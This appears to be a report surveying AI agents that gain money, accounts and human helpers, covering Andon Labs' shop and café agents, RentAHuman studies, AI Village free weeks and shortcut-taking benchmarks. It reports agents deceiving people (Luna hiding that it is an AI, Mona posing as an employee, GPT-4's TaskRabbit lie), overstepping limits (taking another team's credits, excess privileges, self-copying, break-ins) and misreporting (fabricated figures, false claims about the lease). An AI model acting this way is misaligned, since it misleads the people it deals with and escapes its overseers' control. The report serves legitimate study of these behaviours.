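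## Agents run by private operators and markets where agents hire people

The AI Village publishes its transcripts, so outsiders can check much of what its agents did. Private operators usually publish only what they choose to, and some have a commercial reason to make an agent look independent. A few privately run agents have obtained more than the Village's agents did, including a $50,000 gift and full-time staff.

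### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released a bot called Truth Terminal on Twitter in spring 2024. It posted shock humour, memes and thoughts about existence. Helm reported for The Information that it had only a few dozen followers until that summer, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed it and began chatting with it. He then gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

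The bot helped arrange the gift. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, it told Andreessen about its plans, which included launching a cryptocurrency token. He called the bot's terms "acceptable", asked for its bitcoin address and sent the money.

Andreessen's posts brought the bot more attention, and an anonymous developer created a coin called GOAT. In *Truth Terminal*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) put the coin's market value at $300 million that October. Because someone else made the coin, its value doesn't measure what the bot itself had gained.

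Horowitz and Andreessen describe Truth Terminal as autonomous and its posts as independently generated. Ayrey also says the tweets are the bot's own, but he filters its replies before posting them. Outsiders see only the posts he approved, so they can't tell how much of the bot's appeal came from his taste.

### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, drew wide press attention in early February 2026. It was associated with OpenClaw, the scaffold used in the App Store test. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot, as open-source software for building agents that work with limited human oversight. Anyone can therefore set up an agent and give it an account.

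By 5 February, Moltbook was reporting more than 1.6 million registered agents, according to Fortune. The security company Wiz had found that anyone on the internet could access the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained 1.5 million login tokens for agents but only 17,000 human owners.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that this averages about 88 agents per person. A typical owner may have had far fewer. For example, if all but ten owners had registered one agent each, the other ten would have averaged about 148,000.

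Moltbook also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the site "was largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). While the database was open, outsiders could post as any agent, and Nagli found that he could edit existing posts. A striking post from that period is therefore weak evidence that an AI wrote it, and even weaker evidence that the AI did so without being told what to write. Moltbook's team secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

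The agents on Moltbook had accounts, and people outside the site read their posts. But an outsider could not tell from an account how much its owner had done.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a startup founded in 2023, has agents run small businesses to see what they can do. It began with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2026 it signed a three-year lease on a shop in the same city, at $7,500 a month, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna also had internet access and instructions to open a shop and make a profit.

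Luna found contractors on Yelp and advertised for staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist. It interviewed about 20 people over Google Meet with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes. Luna turned down several computer science and physics students because they had never worked in a shop, and hired two full-time workers. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April.

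The Village's agents had received no reply to their formal requests for helpers at a park cleanup. Luna probably got a better response mostly because it was offering a paid job on job-listing sites.

Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, which may also have helped it recruit. It told an Andon Labs employee that disclosing this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant mentioned that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

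Andon Labs handled tasks that required a legal person. It formally employs both workers and guarantees their pay. Luna claimed to have signed the lease, but PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the law required a human notary. Leah Stamm of Andon Labs was Luna's main human contact. The company has a system that compares Luna's actions with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule.

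The shop loses money. In spring, Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000, a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. By September the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). That drop is consistent with five months of the estimated losses, which would total $31,500 to $41,500, although some of the $40,000 may have gone on fitting out the shop. Luna can keep the staff it recruited only as long as Andon Labs covers the losses.

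### Dismissing an employee

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, as some Village agents did with their accounts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training in the meantime.

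Staff eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go, and staff reviewed and carried out the recommendation. If staff had not asked, the worker might have stayed much longer. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, thought a human boss would have acted sooner.

Newspapers disagreed about which model had made the decision. Andon Labs' post, reproduced in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*, a Telugu newspaper article, names Claude Opus 4.8 and adds that most models would have done the same. The company had replayed the situation with seven models. Luna remained lenient after a change of model. In July, when it was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue".

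Felix Carson, one of the clerks, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI, Luna, that had a checklist. Luna keeps track of deliveries and deals with suppliers, while he and his coworkers do the physical work. He sometimes ignores its requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also asked him several times to pick up an electrical cover built into the floor, which it mistook for a loose coaster. He still calls it a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

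### A café in Stockholm

In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by another agent, Mona. Mona advertised for baristas and hired two. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that it also arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent screened the applications, held the phone interviews and made the offers by itself.

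Getting permits depended partly on what proof of identity each office required. Mona applied for outdoor seating through a police website that didn't require BankID, the electronic identification widely used in Sweden. It attached its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. When it applied for an alcohol licence, Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give a person priority.

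Mona was worse at ordering what the café needed. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas set up a shelf to show customers its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves.

Some of these mistakes wasted outsiders' time. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. Willison (2026) considers this worse than the Village's thank-you emails, because the suppliers and police had to deal with errors that no person had checked. He again wants operators to review such actions before agents take them.

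### What outsiders can check about the shops

Reporters have visited Andon Market, bought things there and talked to its staff, so there is little doubt that the shop and the jobs exist. It is harder to establish how much Luna decides by itself. Users of the forum Hacker News asked for logs separating its decisions from those of people. Luna replied with examples, but not the logs, in *On Running a Real Business*, a post published on the shop's thirteenth day. It said it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed employees' schedules without anyone's approval, and had asked the company for help when a checkout tool broke.

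Luna's claims about itself aren't reliable, given what it said about the lease. It also falsely told a reporter that the shop sold tea. Although Luna had employees, it said in the post that it couldn't create accounts on sites like Hacker News, even with permission.

Andon Labs' interests matter too. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing the startup, and admits to helping by writing about it. In September, Andon Labs began offering Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to agents. The company's founders say they run the shop because AI managers are coming anyway and they want to study them first. They publicise their agents' mistakes as well as their successes, but stories about mistakes, such as one about exploding eggs, also attract attention.

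Publishing the full logs would settle much of this. A sample might be enough if outsiders chose the days, because the company couldn't then pick the days when Luna needed the least help.

### The agents that nobody hears about

Truth Terminal might never have appeared in the press if Andreessen hadn't noticed it. People tend to write about agents that have already succeeded, which makes success look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 people each release a bot, and each bot has a one in 1,000 chance of being backed by someone rich and famous. The chance that at least one of them is backed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Newspapers would then report on that bot, and their readers wouldn't hear about the other 999.

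One less successful agent, 0coCeo, left a record because it wrote about itself in *I Made a Starter Pack for AI Accounts*. It describes itself as an autonomous agent running a company on a Claude model. On its fourth day it had 17 followers on the social network Bluesky, three on the streaming site Twitch and no revenue, and it cost about $250 a month to run.

The agent tried to attract people by making a list of eight AI accounts that users could follow together. The first to respond was another bot on the list, which had already exchanged more than 40 messages with the agent. That bot's human operator then liked the announcement. Both already had a connection to the project, so their responses are little evidence of whether the list could attract strangers.

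Gaining seventeen followers in four days isn't especially bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Village's most successful agent on Twitter, gained about 36 a week, or roughly 21 every four days. The lack of income is a clearer failure, though four days is very little time for any new company to earn money.

0coCeo did more than most operators to let people watch, with a live stream and a public dashboard. A stream can show an agent typing commands, but a viewer would also need to see the agent's instructions and any messages from its owner to judge how independent it was. The post is the agent's own account of its work. The poor figures in it are somewhat easier to believe than impressive ones would be, because they don't promote the company.

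Even this case is a selected one. An agent that never gets past a sign-up page won't publish a progress report, and an owner who switches off a disappointing bot has little reason to announce it. The 173 dormant agents on iLands are unusual because somebody counted them. The famous cases can only show what agents have been able to do, usually with help. To estimate how often private agents succeed, a researcher would have to list every agent that started on a platform in a given week and check each one a few months later.

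### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI system getting help from a hired person comes from early 2023, when METR tested an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. The model needed a CAPTCHA solved, and it got help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The evaluators had asked the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

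Many later retellings left out the evaluators' role. GPT-4 wrote the messages to the worker, including the lie, but it couldn't browse the web by itself, so a researcher operated the browser and relayed messages between the two. The researcher had also suggested using TaskRabbit and provided access to the site.

The episode showed that a model could persuade a hired worker to help under a false pretence, but not that it could find the site, open an account and pay someone on its own. Luna has since done more of these steps, though it used a company card and Andon Labs was the legal employer.

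### RentAHuman in February 2026

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people for online and physical tasks. Agents can connect to it through MCP, a standard for linking AI models to outside tools, or through an API, a general interface for software. Within two weeks of opening, RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. The homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties". One listing can offer places to hundreds of workers, and the places in the 303 listings added up to exactly 12,049. The homepage figure was therefore probably the number of places rather than tasks, which made the market look about 40 times as large.

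People, or software controlling a browser, posted 204 of the listings through the ordinary website. Another 99, about a third of the total, came through channels meant for software, with 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. Those 99 came from only 28 identifiers, so a few enthusiasts could have strongly affected that share.

Mehta and Deshkumar treat a third as the minimum share for automated posting, because software can also post through the website. The share posted by AI agents could be lower, since a person can post through the API with a simple script. One MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under several names including "Claude". That speed suggests automation, but it doesn't show who chose the tasks.

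The site's labels described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including every one that came through MCP or the API. Workers therefore had no reliable way to know whether a person or an agent had posted a task.

The tasks varied widely. A poster called Clawdia wanted something delivered to a person in Barcelona at an exact time, and another account offered $10 for photographs of a glacier. A third account, which wrote "I need a body" in its listing, offered $90 for a robot shell design and received 31 applications. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10.

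Mehta and Deshkumar classified between 12% and 17% of the listings as abusive. The share is uncertain because their six categories contain about 35 abusive listings, but their test of screening rules includes 51. These listings included requests for fraudulent accounts, fake social media followers, and someone to impersonate another person at work. They came from people using the website as well as from software. The screening rules caught all 51 with one false alarm, though a poster who knew the rules might have evaded them by rewording a request.

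Workers submitted about two and a half applications for every place, based on the lower of the study's two totals, 29,953 and 50,953. The lower total matches the study's breakdown by channel. But posters had filled only 0.8% of the places by one of the study's figures and 2.4% by another. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no hired worker.

Some posters may have got what they wanted without hiring anyone. In a single trial to see how the process worked, one of the two researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and submitted a screenshot. The page gained a follower, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

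### What workers had to reveal

A later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), examined what the listings required workers to show or do. YeckehZaare gathered 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept 779 after removing advertisements and other posts that didn't offer a task. Two people coded each listing independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

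| What the listing asked for | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 58% |
| Action in the physical world | 49% |
| Photographs | 37% |
| Proof of the worker's identity | 31% |
| Use or verification of an outside account | 24% |
| Repeated work, availability or checks | 19% |
| A public post | 16% |
| Proof of location | 11% |
| Receipts or other financial proof | 10% |

Many listings asked for several of these at once. YeckehZaare scored each listing from 0 to 5 for how much it would expose the worker, and 56% scored 4 or 5. The 438 high-scoring listings had 154 different combinations of requirements. YeckehZaare chose the score's weights, and no workers had tested them, so the individual requirements are more informative than the score.

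The study covers what posters requested, so it doesn't show how many workers complied. Posters had already cancelled 531 of the 981 listings. Some requirements may also have been part of the job itself, such as visiting a place to photograph it.

Of the 779 listings, 72 were labelled on the site as posted by an agent or bot and 676 as posted by a human. Three-quarters of the agent listings involved action in the physical world, compared with 45% of the human ones, as one would expect if agents mainly hire people for things they can't do themselves.

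But the evidence for such a difference is weak. The 72 agent listings came from only 20 displayed names, and 42% of them were for research fieldwork, against 8% of the human listings. YeckehZaare also used a broader measure, which counted any listing that asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks. The agent share was again higher, at 75% to 55%, but without fieldwork the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance. The share of high-scoring listings was nearly the same in both groups.

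The labels are doubtful, since either the posters or the site supplied them. In February the site labelled even the MCP listings as human, so the 72 agent listings that appeared by May may reflect better labelling as much as growth in hiring by agents. An agent that hires people through its owner's account could still be labelled human.

Other marketplaces of this kind were almost empty. Human Pages had one listing in May and none open in August, while GoHireHumans had none in May and four in August. Agents may have little need for such marketplaces because they can use ordinary job sites, as Luna did to find its contractors and staff.

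### Paying for a person's time

A spending cap limits how much help an agent can hire, but it doesn't limit the kind of unpaid help that Village agents received. At February's median price of $25, an agent with a $100 cap could hire four workers for one task each.

The $100 covers the workers' time, but each worker also brings things that the spending figures don't include: the ability to be at a particular place, a legal identity that a bank may already have verified, and perhaps accounts that websites have trusted for years. In May, almost a third of the listings asked for proof of identity and almost a quarter involved an outside account, so posters were asking for these things as well as for labour. They may be worth far more to an agent than the wage, as Schiavo's signature on the venue contract was.

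A supervisor who looks only at spending can't tell what the money bought. The $10 for photographs of a glacier would look the same in the agent's budget as $10 for the use of someone's account. To tell them apart, the supervisor would have to read the task description before the agent posted it.

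## What agents sought without being asked

Most of the agents that raised money, recruited volunteers or opened accounts were told to or needed to for an assigned job. The AI Village's free weeks, when staff set no goal, are better evidence of what agents seek unprompted. Researchers have also tested whether agents take more access or resources than a task requires. In both settings, agents seldom gathered resources for their own sake, but some took more than they needed when they ran into an obstacle.

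### Free weeks in the AI Village

AI Digest has published summaries of at least ten periods between May 2025 and April 2026 in which agents could choose what to do. Staff called some of these periods "holidays" and others "pick your own goal". The shortest ran for four hours over two days, and the last took up most of a month.

The table lists a resource as an aim if getting it was the agents' stated goal, and as a means if at least one agent sought or used it for another project. It excludes help from AI Digest's staff. The entries rely on AI Digest's model-written summaries, which may omit minor attempts.

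| Period | Main activities | Audience | Helpers | New accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 May 2025 | Fundraising report, "One-Million-Reach" plan | Aim | Absent | Absent |
| 12–15 May 2025 | Joint science fiction, plan for a 100-person event | Aim | Absent | Absent |
| 19–25 June 2025 | Online games, browser repairs, user survey | Means | Means | Absent |
| 16–17 July 2025 | Repairs to merchandise stores, role-playing game | Absent | Absent | Absent |
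| 13–15 August 2025 | Collecting photos and environmental data | Means | Means | Means |
| 25–29 August 2025 | Number puzzles, newsletter, bug reports | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 6–10 October 2025 | Computer art, NASA picture bot, news digest, archive of AI papers | Means | Means | Means |
| 8–12 December 2025 | Dashboards, letters to people, guide to memory | Means | Absent | Absent |
| 16–20 February 2026 | Archives, toolkits, essays | Means | Means | Absent |
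| April 2026, agents not fundraising | Role-playing game | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Gaining an audience was the aim in two of the ten periods, a means to the aim in five, and played no part in the other three. Gaining helpers or new accounts was never the aim, but helpers were a means to it in four periods and new accounts in two.

Two of the audience entries are debatable. In June 2025 the agents tried to book Dolores Park for another event, with no recorded purpose, and in December two Claude agents chose to write to people about philosophy. Counting both as aims would raise the total to four periods out of ten.

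The table also makes resource-seeking look more common among individual agents than it was, because a single agent can change an entry. For example, AI Digest describes six agents' projects in October but records only Claude Sonnet 4.5 posting its work on Twitter, where it shared a picture of a branching tree.

### Where the ideas for an audience came from

According to AI Digest, the agents began planning "One-Million-Reach" just after the first fundraiser, and Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed branding ideas. The name suggests a plan to reach a million people, but little else is known about it. The agents had spent more than a month publicising two charities on staff instructions, so they may have just been continuing that work. Two days later they were looking up odd Wikipedia articles and writing a story together.

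People had more influence on the choice of the 100-person event. According to AI Digest, the agents were on the 154th sentence of their story when Binksmith asked them to discuss their next big goal. He passed on several suggestions from viewers, including playing Pokémon and building an AI safety website, and said his favourite was an event for 100 people, which the agents then chose.

Staff also influenced the August project, the only one besides October's in which agents sought all three resources. Binksmith had suggested that the agents explore Twitter and think of a goal that used human helpers, a feature AI Digest was about to introduce. o3 then passed an email check and a security test to open a Twitter account. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't open accounts, and Claude reported "an internal restriction preventing me from creating social media accounts". AI Digest recounts that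 when the helper feature went live, Gemini asked for a photograph of someone's surroundings and received one of a garden.

With less prompting, the agents mostly worked on things they could make or play by themselves. In late August, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an eight-article newsletter about AI, but AI Digest mentions no attempt to find readers for it. In April 2026, most of the agents outside the fundraiser played a role-playing game that the Village's agents had built. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's character dealt 6.8 million points of damage.

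Agents outside the Village have behaved similarly. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents ran continuously, with a lasting memory but no task. It sorts their behaviour into three patterns: building projects, investigating themselves and developing philosophical ideas. None of these is a search for resources, though an agent building a project might start seeking some.

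Agents may also fail to seek a resource, such as a mailing list or a credit card, because they wrongly believe they already have it. While planning the 100-person event, o3 proposed paying for a venue with "the shared Agent Village credit card", which didn't exist.

### An agent that tried to recruit other agents

In these records, DeepSeek-V3.2 made the clearest attempt to gain influence without being asked. In the last week of April 2026, staff asked each agent to build its own interactive world on the web and not to be swayed by what the others were doing. DeepSeek-V3.2 built one, then began pressing the other agents to connect their worlds to its project and to build new worlds that it had invented.

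DeepSeek-V3.2 wanted the other agents to install a script, but the script didn't load. When they declined, DeepSeek-V3.2 posted an "emergency broadcast" with a countdown, complaining that only seven of 14 worlds had joined. GPT-5.1 replied that it was deliberately keeping its own work separate. AI Digest describes the adoption figures as fabricated and attributes the episode to confusion rather than deceit.

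Nobody had asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to recruit other agents. It sought their work for its project, so its recruiting isn't evidence that it valued influence for its own sake.

o3 behaved differently after viewers and agents turned against its leadership in June 2025. During the free week that followed, it drew up a rota for leading the group and put itself last, according to AI Digest.

### Resources that agents kept or lost

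The agents reused some of what they had gained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept using Twitter after the first fundraiser, including for the story reading and the September experiment. By August 2025 its account had 476 followers, and the other agents relied on it to publicise their data project. The Substack blogs that staff had asked for in November 2025 also stayed in use after that goal ended. During the free week of February 2026, one agent published its third article on the site.

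That week, the agents discovered that people who weren't logged in to GitHub couldn't see two of the agents' accounts. AI Digest reports that other agents copied those two agents' work into contributions that the public could see. An agent intent on collecting accounts might have opened replacements instead.

The agents were worse at keeping in touch with volunteers. AI Digest reports that five people came to the Devoe Park cleanup and filled six 30-gallon bags, though its account of the cleanup itself omits the turnout. A few days after the cleanup, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to email 34 volunteers, then found that no contact list existed. The agents had counted only 13 sign-ups the day before the event.

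The agents could also have kept their four merchandise stores, which had taken 44 orders by the end of the 2025 contest. Binksmith told them that the stores would stay open and that they could do what they liked with them. AI Digest recounts that after customers complained about sizes, the agents spent much of their two-day holiday on repairs. Staff then set a new goal, and AI Digest's brief summaries of the next four months don't mention the stores.

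### Why agents drop what they have

An agent might abandon accounts or supporters because it isn't inclined to accumulate them, because it has forgotten them, or because staff have given it another task.

Staff instructions explain much of why the agents dropped old projects. In December 2025, Binksmith asked them to choose "something entirely new" and to note this in their memory. In February 2026, Tekofsky told them they could record that the cleanup was over and encouraged them to pick something different. An agent that followed these instructions would drop its old projects even if it would otherwise have continued them.

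Forgetting explains other cases, such as the agent that stopped recording its Twitter account. Binksmith notes that agents can search the Village's history, but only if they realise there is something they want to recall. An agent that has forgotten an account may therefore never look for it.

The role-playing game of April 2026 is better evidence that the agents weren't inclined to build an audience. They already had Google and GitHub accounts and spent most of a month without an assigned goal, but they mostly pursued higher scores. However, they may have stayed away from the public because the staff had restricted contact with strangers.

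An experiment could separate these explanations. At the start of a free period, staff could give half the agents a list of their accounts, followers and past helpers, without suggesting that they use it. Staff could also tell half of each group that the period would last three months instead of a week. If agents with the list reused more of what they had, forgetting would be an important cause. If agents with the longer period reused more, the frequent changes of goal would be an important cause. If neither made a difference, it would be more plausible that agents were not inclined to reuse what they had.

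### Shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*

The Village can't show how an agent would have behaved under slightly different instructions. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested this by giving ten models seven computing jobs, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one job, a team was about to run out of credits for its cloud service. The agent could reduce usage and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the shortcut was to submit work through a higher-priority account that the agent wasn't supposed to use.

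Each job had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table gives the results for six of the versions, with 210 runs each. Four of the counts were calculated from the percentage differences the researchers published.

| Version of the job | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 |
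| Shortcut forbidden, success described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved method blocked | 37 |

In the two versions that allowed the shortcut, agents took it 17 times when it would help them finish the job and once when it wouldn't. If they had wanted extra credits or access for their own sake, they would probably have taken the shortcut more often when it didn't help with the job. But the jobs were short, so spare credits would have been of little use afterwards. The argument that agents will gather resources because resources help with almost any goal applies more to an agent that expects to need them later.

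Blocking the approved method had a much larger effect on whether agents took shortcuts than stressing the importance of success. When the team was still short of credits after making the permitted savings, GLM-5.1 took 500 from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In 74 of the 83 cases where the logs supported the finding of a shortcut, the agent had tried the approved method first.

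Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved method was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem. The second result suggests that an agent is less likely to take a forbidden resource if it has an acceptable way to stop.

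### Extra access on a simulated computer

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) looked for a wider range of behaviour. Seven models worked as administrators of a simulated Linux computer and completed 2,800 tasks in total, such as creating a user account or finding the program using the most processing power. An AI judge looked for actions that went beyond the task, including gathering unneeded resources, giving the agent more privileges and resisting shutdown. For example, an agent asked to create an account for an auditor might also give itself permanent control of the computer.

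The judge flagged 51 tasks. Human reviewers rejected 11, leaving 40, or 1.4%. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate and accounted for more than half the total, but Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its cases to mistakes. The model could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them before receiving the instructions.

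They also varied the prompt, telling some agents that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and some that people would review their work for shortcuts. The judge flagged 2% of tasks with neither warning, 1% with only the threat, and about 2.1% with the notice of review, whether or not the threat was included. Each group had 700 tasks, so the groups differed by at most eight flagged tasks, which is weak evidence that either warning mattered.

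Direct instructions had a far clearer effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to acquire extra privileges and expand its role, the judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge could recognise obvious cases, but not how many subtle ones it missed.

The judge also flagged longer tasks more often. It flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer. Agents usually take more turns when they are struggling, so this fits the finding that agents take shortcuts when a method is blocked. Some of the increase may instead come from confused agents making more mistakes.

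### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

Agents exceeded their needs much more often when the extra access was already available and nobody had forbidden it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Three of the tools had limited access, three had broader access, and any of the six could do the job. For instance, an agent looking up a meeting might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that searches a whole workspace, including email and files. The researchers also made the limited tools fail temporarily, with problems such as connection errors.

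Six of the 11 models used a broader tool in more than 30% of tasks while at least one limited tool remained untried. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so in 64.9% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in fewer than 10%.

Most of GPT-5.2's cases followed a failure. It chose a broader tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. By this measure, an agent should still try the third limited tool after two have failed. Many people would give up sooner, so some of these choices look more like impatience than an effort to gain access. The risk to the owner is the same either way, since a mistake with a broader tool can expose or damage more.

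Instructions in the prompt only slightly reduced agents' use of unnecessary access when tools were failing, but extra training to prefer limited tools reduced it substantially. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of the packaged skills that agents can call on, also found that agents across model families used more access than they needed, under ordinary conditions and without an attacker misleading them.

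The rates in these studies range from zero to almost 65%, largely because the researchers counted different things. For example, using a permitted tool that is broader than necessary is a smaller step than taking another team's credits against the rules. None of the studies measured whether an agent would build up followers, volunteers or donors beyond what its task needed, so they are indirect evidence about whether agents would do this. Agents might treat a volunteer's time differently from a computer permission.

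### Copies and break-ins

In December 2025, AISI said there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves. Its report describes an automated search of more than 2,700 test transcripts for models deliberately underperforming, but no comparable search for replication attempts, so it is hard to judge how likely AISI would have been to notice one.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) had already tested a related behaviour by putting more than 20 agents under realistic operating pressures and measuring how often they made more copies of themselves than they needed. It concluded that the risk of uncontrolled copying was widespread, and that an agent's success at copying itself was a poor guide to that risk. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's findings, because the job gave the agents a reason to start copying, even if they then made, say, five copies when two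 were enough.

Nothing newer in the public record clearly changes AISI's conclusion. The agent that opened fake accounts in AISI's July 2026 incident was trying to finish a security challenge. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes models that broke into real outside systems during security tests and used that access to pursue their assigned tasks.

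## What these trials can and cannot predict about more capable agents

Developers have already replaced most of the models in these trials with more capable ones. A confusing form or a lost password should stop the newer agents less often. Greater ability is less certain to bring an agent more donors, because donors decide for themselves. Any prediction also depends on how researchers ran the trials, and most trials consisted of a few runs with people nearby.

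### The case for open-world evaluations

Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, large sets of tasks that a program can score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, the paper on the App Store test, argues that these scores can be too high or too low. A task precise enough for a program to score is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so a model can do well on the benchmark without gaining the wider ability. But an agent that could do a job may score zero because a CAPTCHA or a site's limit on requests stops it.

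In an open-world evaluation, researchers can help the agent past an obstacle they aren't trying to measure, because they want to know the most it can do under good conditions. Something that takes $1,000 and careful preparation today may soon be cheap and common, so even one success can give companies and governments time to prepare. Real settings matter especially for followers and donations, because a benchmark can test whether an agent writes a clear appeal but not whether strangers would give money in response.

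The researchers acknowledge several limits. They can afford only a few runs, and results may vary more between runs than between agents, so these evaluations can't reliably rank models. Results from two groups running similar tests may not be comparable. Because people may intervene, readers can't always tell what the agent did on its own. An agent that repeats a test a year later may find more information online, including descriptions of the first attempt. The logs of a long run can be so large that even a careful reader misses something important.

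A single run establishes very little about how often an agent succeeds. By the usual statistical standard, one success rules out only success rates below 5%, and one failure rules out only rates above 95%. Apple's approval of one app is therefore compatible with almost any success rate. The researchers recommend reporting, where the budget allows, the success rate per dollar or the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

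### AI Digest's own caveats

Tekofsky calls the Village's results existence proofs, meaning that they show what can happen but not how often. One reason is that the Village runs only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory. During the 2025 merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded its misclicks in its notes as website faults, then expected its next misclick to be a fault too. A copy without those notes might have listed its product sooner. Gemini's two weeks of failure may therefore reflect its notes as much as its ability.

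The agents also misled one another. Gemini's complaints about broken pages led others to doubt their own computers, and all of them wasted hours on a mailing list that o3 had made up. But sharing information sometimes helped. In a contest to play computer games, agents copied whichever games the others were winning and got higher scores. When AI Digest repeated the contest without the shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it found.

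AI Digest has also given some of the Village's goals to one agent working alone, which typically did about as well as the whole group. A private operator might therefore match many of the Village's results with a single agent. Staff have since split the group chat into two rooms and reserved one for the most capable model from each leading developer. This should make it easier to see what the strongest models can do without interference from weaker ones.

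The Village adds models only after companies release them, however. Its results always lag behind whatever the companies are using internally.

### Whether better tools would have changed the results

Critics of the Village have argued that many of its agents' mistakes came from weak elicitation. Their main evidence is that the same models make fewer such mistakes in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic, which earns money from Claude Code, has put far more work into it than a small charity can put into a scaffold. Claude Code can also give parts of a job to helper agents, which makes it easier for the main agent to keep track of its original goal.

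This comparison mixes the effect of scaffold quality with the effect of the type of task. Models are generally better at programming than at using a computer through its screen, so they would probably make fewer mistakes in Claude Code even if both scaffolds were equally good.

AI Digest tested the criticism more directly by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to the Village, this one running in a scaffold based on Claude Code. Binksmith reports that staff noticed no major difference between the two copies over four months. He concludes that the Village's scaffold probably doesn't limit the agents' performance much, at least compared with the best general-purpose scaffolds.

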